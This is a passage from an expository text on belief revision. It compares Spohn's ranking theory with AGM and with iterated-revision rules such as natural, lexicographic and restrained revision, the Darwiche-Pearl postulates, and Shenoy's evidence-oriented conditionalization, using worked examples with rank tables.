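We still have to show that these ranks reproduce the revision that the construction started from. Suppose the person learns a proposition A. Let layer k be the lowest layer that contains an A-world, and let R be the set of all worlds in layer k and above. By construction, layer k is the core that the person would have after learning R. Since layer k contains some A-worlds, Superexpansion and Subexpansion imply that the core after learning "R and A" is the set of A-worlds in layer k. No A-world lies below layer k, so "R and A" is the same proposition as A. The person's core after learning A is therefore the set of A-worlds in layer k, which is also the core that the ranking function gives.

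Spohn proved this as the first theorem of his 1988 paper. He also showed that no other division into non-empty layers gives the same revisions. His version also covers infinitely many worlds, numbering the layers with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite. He acknowledged that the theorem was already in Lewis's 1973 book on counterfactuals, under a different interpretation. Grove's theorem about spheres, from *Two modellings for theory change* (1988), is the counterpart in AGM's own setting, since each of his spheres is a layer joined to all those below it. Grove also proved an equivalent theorem for orderings of worlds by implausibility. Peppas and Williams, in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change* (1995), likewise constructed revisions from an ordering of models, which serve as worlds.

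Sophia's present core is {s1}. If she learned that s1 is not the actual world, her core would be {s2}. If she learned that the actual world is neither s1 nor s2, her core would be {s3}, and after that come {s4} and {s5}. The construction therefore assigns these worlds the ranks 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The order is right, but s5 had rank 5 in the original table. The gap between s4 and s5 is lost because it can't be inferred from her single revisions.

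Together, the two results mean that the AGM postulates are exactly the laws of a single change in ranking theory. Spohn draws this conclusion in *Ranking Functions, AGM Style*, noting that the ranks imply no stronger general laws for one revision or one contraction. He adds that this gives someone who finds the postulates convincing a reason to accept ranking theory, and someone who thinks one of them is wrong a reason to reject it. The well-known counterexamples to the postulates, such as the case of George the criminal, are therefore problems for both theories.

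Both theories also need a complete ordering of the possible worlds before a revision can start, and twenty yes-or-no questions already give more than a million worlds. For this reason, Goldszmidt and Pearl argue that neither theory is directly usable in a computer system, and they generate the ranks from a short list of rules instead. Each rule has the form "if this, then normally that", with a number for its strength, and their method gives every world the lowest rank that the rules permit.

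In their example, Mary and Bill are invited to a party, and the only rule, with strength 4, is that if Mary goes, Bill stays at home. The rule requires any world in which both go to rank at least 5 above the best world in which Mary goes and Bill doesn't. Their method therefore gives rank 5 to the worlds where both go and rank 0 to the rest. Someone who learns that Mary is going concludes that Bill will stay at home, because κ(Mary goes and Bill goes) = 5 exceeds κ(Mary goes) = 0. To compute the priorities of n rules, the method needs on the order of n² log n tests of whether a set of sentences can be true together, instead of a list of all the worlds. This makes the ordering easier to obtain, but somebody still has to supply the rules and their strengths.

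### Why one revision depends only on the order

The new core consists of the lowest-ranked worlds in which the news is true. To find them, a person only needs to know how the worlds are ordered by rank. Suppose the ranks of s1 to s5 were 0, 1, 20, 21 and 40 instead of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the other eight worlds kept their order above s5. Sophia would believe B to degree 20 instead of 2, and C to degree 21 instead of 3. Yet each of the 8,191 consistent pieces of news that her thirteen worlds allow would lead her to the same new beliefs as before, so no single revision could distinguish the two sets of ranks.

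As in Bob's case, her new beliefs don't depend on how firmly she accepts the news. If she comes to believe D to degree n above 0, her ranks change as follows.

| World | Rank before | Rank after D→n | If n = 1 | If n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | n | 1 | 5 |
| s2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s3 | 2 | n + 2 | 3 | 7 |
| s4 | 3 | n + 3 | 4 | 8 |
| s5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The D-worlds, s2 and s5, move down by 1, and the others move up by n. Whatever n is, s2 is the only world with rank 0, so n changes how strongly she holds her new beliefs but not which ones she holds. If n is 1, she believes not-A to degree 1, B to degree 3 and C to degree 4. If n is 5, she believes all three to degree 4. None of these degrees can exceed 4, because s5 is also a D-world and stays 4 ranks above s2 however firmly she accepts D.

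Huber's own figures in *Belief Revision II* are larger. Sophia starts by believing A to degree 1, not-D to degree 2, B to degree 5 and C to degree 7, and then comes to believe D to degree 13. Afterwards she believes B to degree 7, not-A to degree 7 and C to degree 6. Her new beliefs are the same as in the smaller table, but here the news weakens her belief in C from 7 to 6, while in the smaller table it strengthens it from 3 to 4. A list of her beliefs before and after the news doesn't show this difference, because she believes C throughout in both cases.

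An AGM theorist can fairly reply that Sophia doesn't need the ranks here. If she revised her beliefs only once, an ordering of worlds would determine what she should believe, and the ranks would add only how firmly she should believe it. But the value of n affects the order of the worlds after s2. If n is 1, the next world is s1, where there was no such forecast, and if n is 5, it is s5, where the forecast is wrong. This order starts to matter on Tuesday, when Sophia looks out of the window and sees that the sun is shining.

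## A second surprise: why an ordering of beliefs does not settle repeated revision

Since Monday, Sophia has believed that the forecast predicts rain for both days (D) and that forecasts are always right (C). Together these imply that it rains on Tuesday (B). But on Tuesday the sun shines, so she has to accept not-B and give up C or D. D is false if she misheard the forecast, and C is false if forecasts sometimes err.

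Huber points out that AGM does not help her make this choice. On Monday she had a belief set and an entrenchment ordering. The revision used both but produced only a new belief set, the one with the core {s2}. AGM does not determine whether D is now more entrenched than C, less entrenched, or equally entrenched. Peter Gärdenfors and Hans Rott named the missing requirement "categorical matching" in 1995. It requires a change of belief to end in the same kind of state it began with, so that the next change also has an ordering to use.

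AGM settles a second revision when the later news is compatible with what the person believes after the earlier news. By Inclusion and Preservation, the person simply adds the later news to those beliefs. By Superexpansion and Subexpansion, the result is the same as if they had learned both things at once, as Friedman and Halpern note in *Belief Revision*. AGM leaves the second revision open only when the later news contradicts what the person believes after the earlier news.

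Sophia can't close the gap by reusing Monday's ordering, because that ordering supports two answers. If she revises her original beliefs by not-B alone, she arrives at s3, where nobody forecast rain for both days and forecasts are always right. If she revises them by "D and not-B", she arrives at s5, where there was such a forecast and it was wrong about Tuesday. To choose, she must already know how much the forecast should still count.

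### Two ways to reorder the worlds

Spohn set out this problem in 1988. He had found it clearly stated in only one earlier work, a 1976 paper by William Harper on the corresponding problem for probabilities. Before introducing numbers, Spohn looked for a rule that derives a new order of the worlds from the old order and the news. He considered two such rules, which later became standard under names that other writers gave them.

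Lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak proposed in 1994, puts every world where the news is true ahead of every world where it is false, and keeps the old order within each group. Natural revision, which Craig Boutilier proposed in 1996, moves only the most plausible worlds where the news is true to the front and keeps the rest in their old order. The two rules give opposite results for Sophia's worlds.

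| Rule | Order after she learns D | Most plausible world with a dry Tuesday | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural revision | s2, s1, s3, s4, s5, then the rest | s3 | D (she misheard) |
| Lexicographic revision | s2, s5, the other three D-worlds, then s1, s3, s4 and the rest | s5 | C (forecasts sometimes err) |

These are the same two answers we got from Monday's ordering. Under natural revision, as Friedman and Halpern explain, someone who hears news that conflicts with their present beliefs ends up as if they had never heard the earlier news it conflicts with. Under lexicographic revision, they keep believing the earlier news whenever it is logically compatible with the later news, however implausible the two are together.

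Neither policy is sensible in every case. Friedman and Halpern repeat an example from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl in which somebody sees a strange animal and takes it for a bird. Looking closer, they see that it is red. Then an expert tells them that it is a mammal. Natural revision makes them give up the belief that it is red, although the expert said nothing about its colour. *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Booth and Chandler 2018) has an example that can be used against lexicographic revision. You hear that a woman is a professional archer and then learn that she missed the target from five yards. Most people would now doubt that she is a professional, but lexicographic revision keeps that belief because professionals can miss.

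### Spohn's objections to both rules

Spohn had three complaints about these rules, some stronger than others: they don't let a person undo a change, they make the order in which news arrives matter too much, and they treat all news as equally firm.

Reversibility fails because an ordering without gaps loses information. *Non-monotonic Reasoning and the Reversibility of Belief Change* (Hunter 2013) proves this for far more than Spohn's two rules. Its example fits the four worlds about Ms Smith and her party. Eva and Finn both believe that the party will not support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it anyway, so their core is {w3}, but they differ about the other worlds.

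Eva: {w3}, then {w1, w2, w4}

Finn: {w3}, then {w1, w2}, then {w4}

Both now learn that the party will support the subsidy. The worlds where it does, w1 and w2, are equally plausible for each of them, so both worlds move to the front. If the rule keeps the old order among the remaining worlds, Eva and Finn end up with the same ordering: {w1, w2}, then {w3}, then {w4}. Then they hear that the report was a mistake. Any rule that works only on orderings must now send both of them to the same state, so it can't return each to their original state. The difference between their original states matters, because if they had learned at the start that Ms Smith would vote against the subsidy, Finn would have concluded that the party supports it, and Eva would have had no opinion on whether it does.

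With ranks, Eva and Finn can undo the revision. Suppose Eva gives w3 rank 0 and the others rank 1, and Finn differs only in giving w4 rank 2. After both accept the report to degree 1, w3 has rank 1 for both of them, but w4 has rank 2 for Eva and 3 for Finn. If they then come to believe to degree 1 that the party will not support the subsidy, each regains exactly their original ranks.

Spohn required belief changes to be reversible, which goes further than the example justifies. To undo the change, Eva and Finn must know how firmly they believed the opposite before, and someone who remembers that could perhaps remember the rest of their earlier state too. A Bayesian who becomes certain of something also cannot recover the old probabilities from the new ones. Hunter's proof shows that orderings lose information, but we need another reason to think that the lost information should affect later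 beliefs.

The complaint about the order of information is stronger. Suppose Sophia, with no opinion on either matter, hears that the bridge is closed and then that the library is closed. Later she learns that only one of them is closed. Lexicographic revision makes her believe it is the library, because she heard about it last, and natural revision makes her believe it is the bridge, because she heard about it first. If she had learned both facts in a single message, both rules would leave her undecided. With ranks, she keeps the firmer belief. If she accepted the closure of the bridge to degree 2 and that of the library to degree 1, she concludes that the bridge is closed, whichever she heard about first.

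But the order can still matter under Spohn's own rule. He proved that two changes commute when the person starts by disbelieving none of the combinations in which at least one of the two propositions is true. They also commute when the propositions are independent in his sense, because each change then alters only its own part of the sum. D and not-B are not independent for Sophia. If she first accepts D to degree 3 and then not-B to degree 1, she ends up in s5, with a dry Tuesday and an unreliable forecast. If she makes the same changes in the reverse order, she ends up in s2 and believes again that it rains on Tuesday. Spohn required only that information which merely accumulates should commute, and accepted that the order may matter when two pieces of news conflict.

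Spohn's most important objection concerns how firmly new information is accepted. Lexicographic revision moves even the least plausible D-world ahead of the most plausible not-D-world, which he thought only the most certain information could justify. Even if s5 had rank 500, Sophia would still choose it over s3. Natural revision treats the news as barely acceptable, so she may drop it as soon as another of her beliefs turns out false.

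Natural revision can make Sophia give up a belief because of unrelated news. She believes to degree 1 that the bakery will open on Friday and sees no connection between that and the weather. On Monday, D with the bakery open has rank 1, D with the bakery closed has rank 2, and s1 with the bakery closed has rank 1. When she learns D, natural revision promotes only the world where D is true and the bakery opens. If she then hears that the bakery is closed, the most plausible remaining world is s1 with the bakery closed, so she stops believing that there was such a forecast. Under Spohn's rule, all D-worlds move together, so she keeps D for every n above 0.

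Someone who works only with orderings could answer that Sophia should use natural revision for rumours and lexicographic revision for what she sees herself. But this answer makes revision depend on something besides the content of the news. Spohn likewise concluded that a person needs to specify how firmly they accept the news, and added that the ordering of worlds must allow gaps.

### What Sophia believes at each strength

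After Sophia accepts D to degree n, s3 has rank n + 2 and s5 has rank 4. These are the most plausible worlds where Tuesday is dry, so what she believes when she sees the sun depends on which of them has the lower rank.

| Degree to which she accepted D | Rank of s3 | Rank of s5 | After she sees the sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | gives up D, keeps C, expects a sunny Wednesday |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | believes that exactly one of C and D is true |
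| 3 | 5 | 4 | gives up C, keeps D, does not expect a sunny Wednesday |

On the supposition that D is false, she disbelieves in a dry Tuesday to degree 2. On the supposition that D is true, she disbelieves in it to degree 4. The sunshine therefore counts against D with a weight of 4 − 2 = 2, and D survives only if she accepted it more firmly than that. In general, where X is the earlier news and Y the later, she gives up X when

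n + κ(Y|not-X) < κ(Y|X)

In Huber's version of the story, which uses larger ranks, she accepts D to degree 13. The sunshine then makes her give up C and again expect a sunny Wednesday, because in his ranks, if the forecast is wrong, it is most plausibly wrong about both days.

The table depends on the original rank of s5, which was 5. If it had been 4 instead, the worlds would still be in the same order, s1, s2, s3, s4, s5 and then the rest, so any one revision on its own would give the same new beliefs as before. But s5 would have rank 3 after she accepts D.

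| Degree to which she accepted D | If s5 started at rank 5 | If s5 started at rank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives up D | undecided between C and D |
| 2 | undecided between C and D | gives up C |
| 3 | gives up C | gives up C |

Two people can therefore have the same beliefs in the same order of entrenchment, accept the same two pieces of news to the same degree, and end up with different beliefs. If one gives up C while the other is undecided, the ordering alone can't determine their responses. Spohn arrived at this result by allowing empty layers in the ordering of worlds. In the original ranks, no world has rank 4. Deleting this empty layer moves s5 to rank 4 and makes the two states indistinguishable.

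The tables show that if there are degrees of acceptance between those of natural and lexicographic revision, then the old order and the content of the news don't determine the new order. Something else has to, and ranks are one candidate. An opponent may say that this argument assumes what it should prove, because "degree 2" means nothing to someone who has only an ordering, and may rightly add that the tables don't show that people have ranks. Whether ranks mean anything outside such calculations depends on whether one could infer them from a person's changes of belief, which is a question for repeated contraction.

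### Four postulates for repeated revision

Most writers after Spohn at first looked for postulates to restrict how a person may reorder the worlds, as the AGM postulates restrict single changes, rather than accept his numbers. The most influential are the four that Darwiche and Pearl (1997) proposed in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*. They objected that AGM does not protect people's conditional beliefs, and so lets them respond to a sequence of observations in ways that make no sense. In the table, a person learns X and then Y.

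| Postulate | What it requires of beliefs | What it requires of the order of worlds when the person learns X |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If Y entails X, learning X beforehand makes no difference to the beliefs after Y. | X-worlds keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If Y contradicts X, learning X beforehand makes no difference to the beliefs after Y. | Worlds where X is false keep their order among themselves. |
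| C3 | If Y alone would make the person believe X, they also believe X after learning X and then Y. | An X-world that was more plausible than a not-X-world stays more plausible. |
| C4 | If Y alone would not make the person disbelieve X, they do not disbelieve it after learning X and then Y. | An X-world that was at least as plausible as a not-X-world stays at least as plausible. |

By C1, someone who learns that a plant is a tree and then that it is a pine should believe what they would have believed if they had heard only that it was a pine. Huber illustrates C2 with a report that Sophia had no wine, followed by a report that she had red wine. By C2, the hearer should believe what they would have believed if they had heard only the second report.

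Darwiche and Pearl proved that the two columns are equivalent for any revision that satisfies the AGM postulates. The main idea is to ask what a person would believe on learning that the actual world is either u or v. Their answer shows which they find more plausible. If X is true in both worlds, this news entails X, so C1 requires their answer to be the same whether or not they learned X first. Learning X therefore can't change the order of u and v. The same test proves the rest. For C3, suppose that X is true in u and false in v, and that u is more plausible. On learning that one of the two is actual, the person believes it is u, and therefore believes X. C3 requires them to believe X on this news even if they learned X first, so u must still be more plausible than v.

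In 1994, Darwiche and Pearl first stated the postulates for belief sets, and Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann noticed that in this form C2 contradicts AGM. Suppose Clara believes only that Ms Smith votes with her party, so her core is {w1, w4}. Ines believes only that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy, so her core is {w1, w3}. Both learn that the party supports the subsidy, and both now have the core {w1}. Then they learn that it doesn't. By C2, the earlier news should make no difference, so Clara should end up in {w4} and Ines in {w3}. But just before the correction they had exactly the same beliefs, so if revision depended only on the belief set and the news, they would have to end up with the same beliefs.

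Darwiche and Pearl repaired this in 1997 by letting a revision operate on a person's whole epistemic state, which includes more than their beliefs. Friedman and Halpern think this is the right way to read AGM in general. The same postulates then apply to each state's belief set, and there is no contradiction because Clara and Ines have the same beliefs but are in different states.

Spohn's rule satisfies C1 and C2 for every n, since it shifts the X-worlds as one block and the not-X-worlds as another. To check the other two, take an X-world u and a not-X-world v. The rule changes the distance between them as follows:

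κ′(v) − κ′(u) = κ(v) − κ(u) + (n − τ(X))

Here τ(X) is the two-sided rank of X before the change. If n is at least τ(X), the change doesn't weaken the belief in X. The distance then stays the same or shifts in favour of u, so u keeps any advantage it had, and C3 and C4 hold.

C3 and C4 can fail if n is smaller than τ(X). Sophia originally believes C to degree 3, with s3, where C is true, at rank 2 and s4, where C is false, at rank 3. If a colleague's doubts lower her belief in C to degree 2, s4 drops to rank 2 and ties with s3, which violates C3. If they lower it to degree 1, s4 drops to rank 1 and becomes more plausible than s3, which violates C4 as well. Huber says without qualification that ranking theory satisfies all four postulates, and he is right about learning in the ordinary sense. Spohn said that lowering a belief is a response to a reason against it, so it would be odd to say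 that Sophia learns C from her colleague.

The postulates still don't determine what Sophia should believe on Tuesday. Not-B neither entails D nor contradicts it, so C1 and C2 don't apply. Learning not-B alone on Monday would have led her to s3, where D is false, so the conditions of C3 and C4 are not met either. Natural and lexicographic revision both satisfy all four postulates but give opposite answers.

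For this reason, logicians added further conditions. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, require that if an X-world was at least as plausible as a not-X-world, it becomes strictly more plausible than that world when the person learns X. This excludes natural revision, which leaves ties among the less plausible worlds as they were. Spohn's rule meets the condition exactly when n is greater than τ(X), meaning that the person comes to believe X more firmly than before.

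Booth and Meyer's own proposal, restrained revision, moves the most plausible X-worlds to the front, keeps every strict preference among the remaining worlds, and breaks ties in favour of X. It handles the red bird correctly. When the person learns that the animal is red, restrained revision breaks the tie between red and other mammals in favour of red ones, so the belief that it is red survives the expert's correction. But it doesn't solve the bakery problem. The world with no forecast and a closed bakery was strictly more plausible than the one with the forecast and a closed bakery. Restrained revision keeps them in that order, so Sophia still gives up D when she finds the shop closed. For Tuesday's sunshine, it gives the same result as natural revision.

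### Two coins and five informants

All the rules in this section, including Spohn's when used for learning, satisfy C1 and C2. A good counterexample to either would therefore count against all of them. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker offered counterexamples to both in *Iterated Belief Revision* (2009).

His case against C2 concerns two fair coins, tossed in separate rooms. Alice tells you that coin A came up heads, Bert independently tells you that coin B did, and you believe them. Then two more reliable informants, also independent of each other, contradict them. Carla tells you that coin A came up tails, and Dora that coin B did. Finally Elmer, the most reliable of all, tells you that coin A came up heads. You should presumably still believe that coin B came up tails, because Elmer has contradicted Carla but not Dora. But if what you learned from Carla and Dora was that both coins came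 up tails, Elmer's report contradicts it. C2 then requires you to revise as if you had never learned it, so you should go back to believing Bert's report that coin B came up heads.

Ranks show where this goes wrong. HT means heads in room A and tails in room B, and the other pairs work the same way. After Alice and Bert, let HH have rank 0, HT and TH rank 1, and TT rank 2.

| How you take in Carla's and Dora's reports | TT | HT | TH | HH | After Elmer |
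|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one piece of news, "both tails", to degree 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | coin B came up heads |
| As two pieces of news, each to degree 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | coin B came up tails |

If you take in the reports separately, you reach the right answer without violating C2, because Elmer's news contradicts Carla's report but not Dora's. Lexicographic revision also gives the right answer if it treats the reports one by one. Natural revision goes wrong before Elmer's news arrives, because Dora's report makes you drop Carla's and believe that coin A came up heads.

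Stalnaker could reply that the two reports arrive at the same moment, so they need not be put in sequence. Spohn's more general rule, modelled on Jeffrey's, can handle this case because it lets an experience set the ranks of several alternatives at once. Here it could assign 0, 3, 3 and 6 to the four outcomes in a single step. But then the proposition "both coins came up tails" doesn't fully describe the input. Someone who hears it from a single witness and someone who hears the halves from independent witnesses accept the same proposition, yet they should respond differently to Elmer.

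A similar example can be used against C1. Ann tells Sophia that the museum is open, Ben tells her that it is closed, and she forms no opinion. Then Ann tells her that the bridge is closed, and Sophia believes it. She later sees a lorry blocking the bridge. Ann was right, so Sophia trusts her more and concludes that the museum is open. If she had seen the lorry without first hearing Ann's report about the bridge, she would not have concluded this. But what she saw entails that the bridge is closed, so by C1 that report should have made no difference.

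The natural defence is that Sophia also learned that Ann said the bridge is closed, which the sight of the lorry doesn't entail. If the worlds specify who said what, C1 no longer applies and there is no counterexample. Spohn's rule has the same restriction, since it covers only cases in which the experience bears directly on X and on nothing else. The defence works, but it limits the postulates to complete descriptions of the evidence, and they include no test for completeness. Stalnaker concludes that a theory that can't represent information about one's sources can contribute little of substance to an account of repeated revision. This applies to ranking theory as much as to its rivals, although a ranking function over a richer set of worlds can represent such information.

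C1 and C2 are also limited to news about a world that stays the same. In *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update*, Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2023) study news about a world that has changed, for example because a robot has moved a book across a table. They find that each of the two postulates is inconsistent with the standard postulates for that kind of change.

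### How much one can do without numbers

The best reason to prefer orderings to ranks is that they require weaker assumptions. Sophia could probably confirm that she finds s5 less plausible than s4. The ranks 2, 3 and 5 also imply that the step from s4 to s5 is twice as large as the step from s3 to s4, which is a much stronger claim.

Friedman and Halpern add that how a person should revise depends on the status of their observations, which most postulates leave unspecified. Suppose a person observes only what is true and never has to retract an observation. Then they can't observe X and later not-X, and their epistemic state can be a list of everything they have observed, together with their original ordering of the worlds. After each observation, they revise their original beliefs by the conjunction of the whole list. This is a complete theory of repeated revision that uses only AGM and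 a list. If Sophia knows that the forecast predicted rain and sees that it isn't raining, she must give up C, whatever the strengths of her beliefs.

One objection is that Sophia may have misheard, but Friedman and Halpern can treat this as a question about the world. Strictly speaking, she observed that it sounded as if the forecast predicted rain, and she can be certain of that. The worlds must then also specify whether she heard correctly, and her original ordering must determine which is more plausible, that she misheard and Tuesday is dry, or that she heard correctly and the forecast was wrong. She can then decide between these on Tuesday without changing the ordering.

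This reply seems to work for any finite example, but it requires the original ordering to compare every combination of errors in advance, such as two unreliable witnesses with one broken instrument. When the errors are independent, ranking theory gets these comparisons by adding a few numbers. This replaces a long list of stipulated comparisons with a short list of numbers, which somebody has to justify.

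A newer family of rules, which Booth and Chandler call proper ordinal interval operators, lies between the two. Each rule gives every world a better and a worse position on one scale. The better positions alone reproduce the old order of plausibility, and so do the worse positions alone. When the person learns X, each X-world counts at its better position and every other world at its worse position. A final step moves the most plausible X-worlds to the front, which guarantees that the person believes X.

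Which belief Sophia gives up depends on how the better position of s5 compares with the worse position of s3. If s5 comes first, she gives up C; if s3 comes first, she gives up D; and if they are level, she is undecided. The scale has an order but no distances, so the theory reproduces all three results from the table of strengths without using numbers. Lexicographic revision is the special case in which every better position comes before every worse position, and restrained revision also belongs to the family.

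Booth and Chandler thus concede Spohn's 1988 point that a plain ordering of worlds contains too little information to represent a state of belief. They reject the view that a person's responses to single pieces of news determine their responses to sequences. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion by showing that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates permit revision policies that no ordering of worlds can represent.

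Ranking theorists also have to answer the result that Spohn's rule is inconsistent with an axiom Rohit Parikh proposed in 1999. Under this axiom, if a person's beliefs divide into parts about separate subjects, news about one subject should leave the beliefs about the other unchanged. The second version of the bakery case, in which a wrong forecast makes Sophia give up her belief about the bakery, shows how Spohn's rule can violate the axiom. A ranking theorist can reply that the two subjects are not separate for her in that case, even if the sentences make them look separate, because ranking theory judges independence by how firmly people believe combinations of things, while Parikh's axiom judges it by what they believe.

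The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its July 2026 revision, still lists repeated change among the much-discussed problems of the field. The interval rules have two weaknesses that ranks do not. First, they determine the new order of the worlds but not the new intervals. Monday's intervals therefore determine what Sophia believes after Tuesday's sunshine, but not how she should respond if Wednesday brings another surprise. The rules leave the same gap after two revisions that AGM leaves after one. Second, the intervals belong to her state of mind, not to the news, so D moves her worlds by the same amount whether she heard the forecast from a meteorologist or through a neighbour's wall.

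## Several witnesses report what one disbelieves: evidence that comes with a strength

A meteorologist's forecast should change Sophia's beliefs more than the same words heard through a neighbour's wall. Several weak sources should also be able to change her mind together, even if none of them could alone. In the cases so far, one report was enough to change her mind, but in this one she needs four.

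Sophia believes that her friend Tom is abroad this week. Let A be the proposition that he is in town. She disbelieves it to degree 3, so τ(A) = −3. On Monday a market trader tells her that she saw Tom in town. The postman tells her the same on Tuesday, a schoolboy on Wednesday and the librarian on Thursday. The four don't know each other. Sophia thinks each of them only slightly reliable on this question, because people easily mistake one man for another. Suppose that each report has strength 1, meaning that it raises τ(A) by 1.

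Sophia also believes, to degree 2, that Tom's flat is dark in the evenings. Her ranks change as follows.

| World | Tom in town (A) | Flat dark | Before | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| t2 | no | no | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| t3 | yes | no | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| t4 | yes | yes | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| τ(A) | | | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
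| τ(flat dark) | | | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On Monday and Tuesday her core stays {t1}, so her beliefs don't change. On Wednesday her core grows to {t1, t3}, and she no longer has an opinion about Tom or his flat. On Thursday it shrinks to {t3}, and she believes that he is in town with his lights on. Without the first two reports, the last two would not have changed her mind.

AGM doesn't allow this. The Success postulate requires Sophia to believe on Monday that Tom is in town, no matter how sure she was that he was away or who told her. Natural and lexicographic revision both satisfy Success, so they differ only in how easily she may later change her mind back.

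In *Ranking Functions, AGM Style*, Spohn calls a change of strength 1 a minimal enhancement. He observes that the rank of a disbelieved proposition is the number of minimal enhancements it takes before the core first grows. For the proposition that Tom is in town, that number is 3.

### The rule for evidence with a strength

Shenoy (1991), in *On Spohn's Rule for Revision of Beliefs*, reformulated Spohn's rule so that its number describes the evidence instead of the result. Spohn later gave this version the name evidence-oriented conditionalization and the symbol A↑n. It changes the rank of each world like this:

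κ′(w) = κ(w) − m, if w is an A-world

κ′(w) = κ(w) + n − m, if w is not an A-world

where m = min{κ(A), n}

The rule adds n to the rank of every not-A-world, which makes those worlds less plausible, and then subtracts m from every rank so that the lowest is 0 again. If Sophia disbelieves A, the lowest rank among the not-A-worlds rises from 0 to n, while the lowest among the A-worlds is still κ(A), so m is the smaller of n and κ(A). If she doesn't disbelieve A, some A-world still has rank 0, so m is 0.

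The two-sided rank of A rises by exactly n, because m cancels out:

τ′(A) = (κ(not-A) + n − m) − (κ(A) − m) = τ(A) + n

Result-oriented conditionalization, A→n, sets the degree of belief in A to n. Each rule can replace the other. Spohn's chapter in Hansson's volume gives the conversion:

A→n has the same effect as A↑(n − τ(A))

To bring Sophia from −3 to a belief of degree 1, the evidence must have strength 1 − (−3) = 4, which is the combined strength of the four reports. If n − τ(A) is negative, the person needs evidence against A. For example, if a colleague's doubts lower Sophia's belief that forecasts are reliable from degree 3 to degree 2, they are evidence of strength 1 that forecasts sometimes err. Spohn's *Ranking Functions, AGM Style* gives the strength as κ(A) + n, which is correct only if the person does not already believe A.

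The two rules therefore permit the same changes, but for people with different starting beliefs, one fixes the strength of the evidence and the other fixes the resulting degree of belief. Suppose Clara has no opinion on where Tom is and also hears the trader. A report of strength 1 is enough to make Clara believe that he is in town, while Sophia still believes that he is away. If both instead apply A→1, they end up believing to degree 1 that he is in town, and Sophia must have found the trader far more convincing than Clara did.

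### Why the order of reports does not matter

Shenoy's main idea was to treat a report as a ranking function of its own. A report that A is true, with strength n, gives rank 0 to every A-world and rank n to every other world. To take it in, a person adds its ranks to their own, world by world, and subtracts whatever number brings the lowest total back to 0. If e₁ and e₂ are two reports and K is the lowest total, the result is

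κ′(w) = κ(w) + e₁(w) + e₂(w) − K

Sophia gets the same ranks if she subtracts after each report. Each subtraction lowers the ranks of all worlds by the same amount, so it doesn't change the differences between them. Those differences determine the final ranks because the lowest must be 0. The order of the reports doesn't matter either, because numbers have the same sum in any order. The proof also covers reports about different propositions.

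The result of the rule A→n depends on the order in which the changes are made. If Sophia sets her belief in A first to degree 1 and then to degree 3, she ends at 3, and in the reverse order she ends at 1. In Shenoy's example, somebody with no opinion about the weather hears on the radio that it is snowing, and believes it to degree 1. Five minutes later they look out of the window, see only wind blowing old snow about, and believe to degree 1 that it is not snowing. If they applied the same two changes in reverse, they would end up believing that it is snowing.

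Shenoy doesn't regard this as a fault, because the reversed sequence doesn't correspond to anything in the story. The look out of the window cancelled the radio report and still left a belief of degree 1, so its strength was 2. Evidence of strength 1 for snow and strength 2 against it gives the same result in either order.

The same conversion explains why the order mattered when Sophia accepted the rainy forecast (D) to degree 3 and the dry Tuesday (not-B) to degree 1. One order led her to s5, where the forecast was wrong, and the other to s2, where it rains after all.

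| Order | Strength of the evidence for D | Strength of the evidence for not-B | Most plausible world afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| D first | 4 | 5 | s5 |
| not-B first | 5 | 3 | s2 |

When D comes first, τ(D) starts at −1, so reaching 3 takes evidence of strength 4. This lowers τ(not-B) from −2 to −4, so raising it to 1 takes strength 5. When not-B comes first, reaching 1 takes only strength 3, and D then needs strength 5 to reach 3. The two sequences therefore contained different evidence. If Sophia receives evidence of strength 4 for D and 5 for not-B, she ends up in s5 in either order. If the strengths are 5 for D and 3 for not-B, she ends up in s2 in either order.

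### Taking a report back

Suppose that on Friday Sophia learns that the trader was talking about a different Tom. She can subtract the trader's report just as she added it. She lowers by 1 the ranks of the worlds where Tom is away, then shifts all the ranks so that the lowest is 0 again. This gives t1 to t4 the ranks 0, 2, 0 and 2. These are the ranks she would have if only the other three people had spoken to her.

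Subtraction always works when the strengths are finite. Adding a report and then subtracting it returns every world to its old rank, except perhaps for a constant shared by all worlds. That constant is 0, because the lowest rank must be 0 both before and after. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, Sophia can remove Monday's report without going back through the later ones, as long as she remembers its strength.

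Under A→n, she could undo the trader's report by setting τ(A) back to −3 on Monday evening. Doing this on Friday would also undo the reports of the postman, the schoolboy and the librarian.

Shenoy says that probability theory has no such general way to recover what was added. But someone who multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by 3 can divide them by 3 again, unless a probability has dropped to 0. Shenoy avoids the corresponding problem with ranks by allowing only finite ranks for worlds. Sophia couldn't subtract a report of infinite strength either.

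### When two reports are really one

Adding strengths is correct only if the reports are independent. Shenoy notes that a report added to itself supports the same beliefs twice as strongly. Suppose the postman never saw Tom and only repeated what the trader had told him. If Sophia still adds 1 for the postman, she reaches τ(A) = 1 on Thursday and believes that Tom is in town. But she has heard only three independent witnesses and should be undecided.

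To calculate what a report is worth, we can let the worlds also specify who says what. Let X be the proposition that the trader says she saw Tom. If Sophia is certain that the trader said this, the definition of conditional rank gives

τ(A|X) = τ(A) + κ(X|not-A) − κ(X|A)

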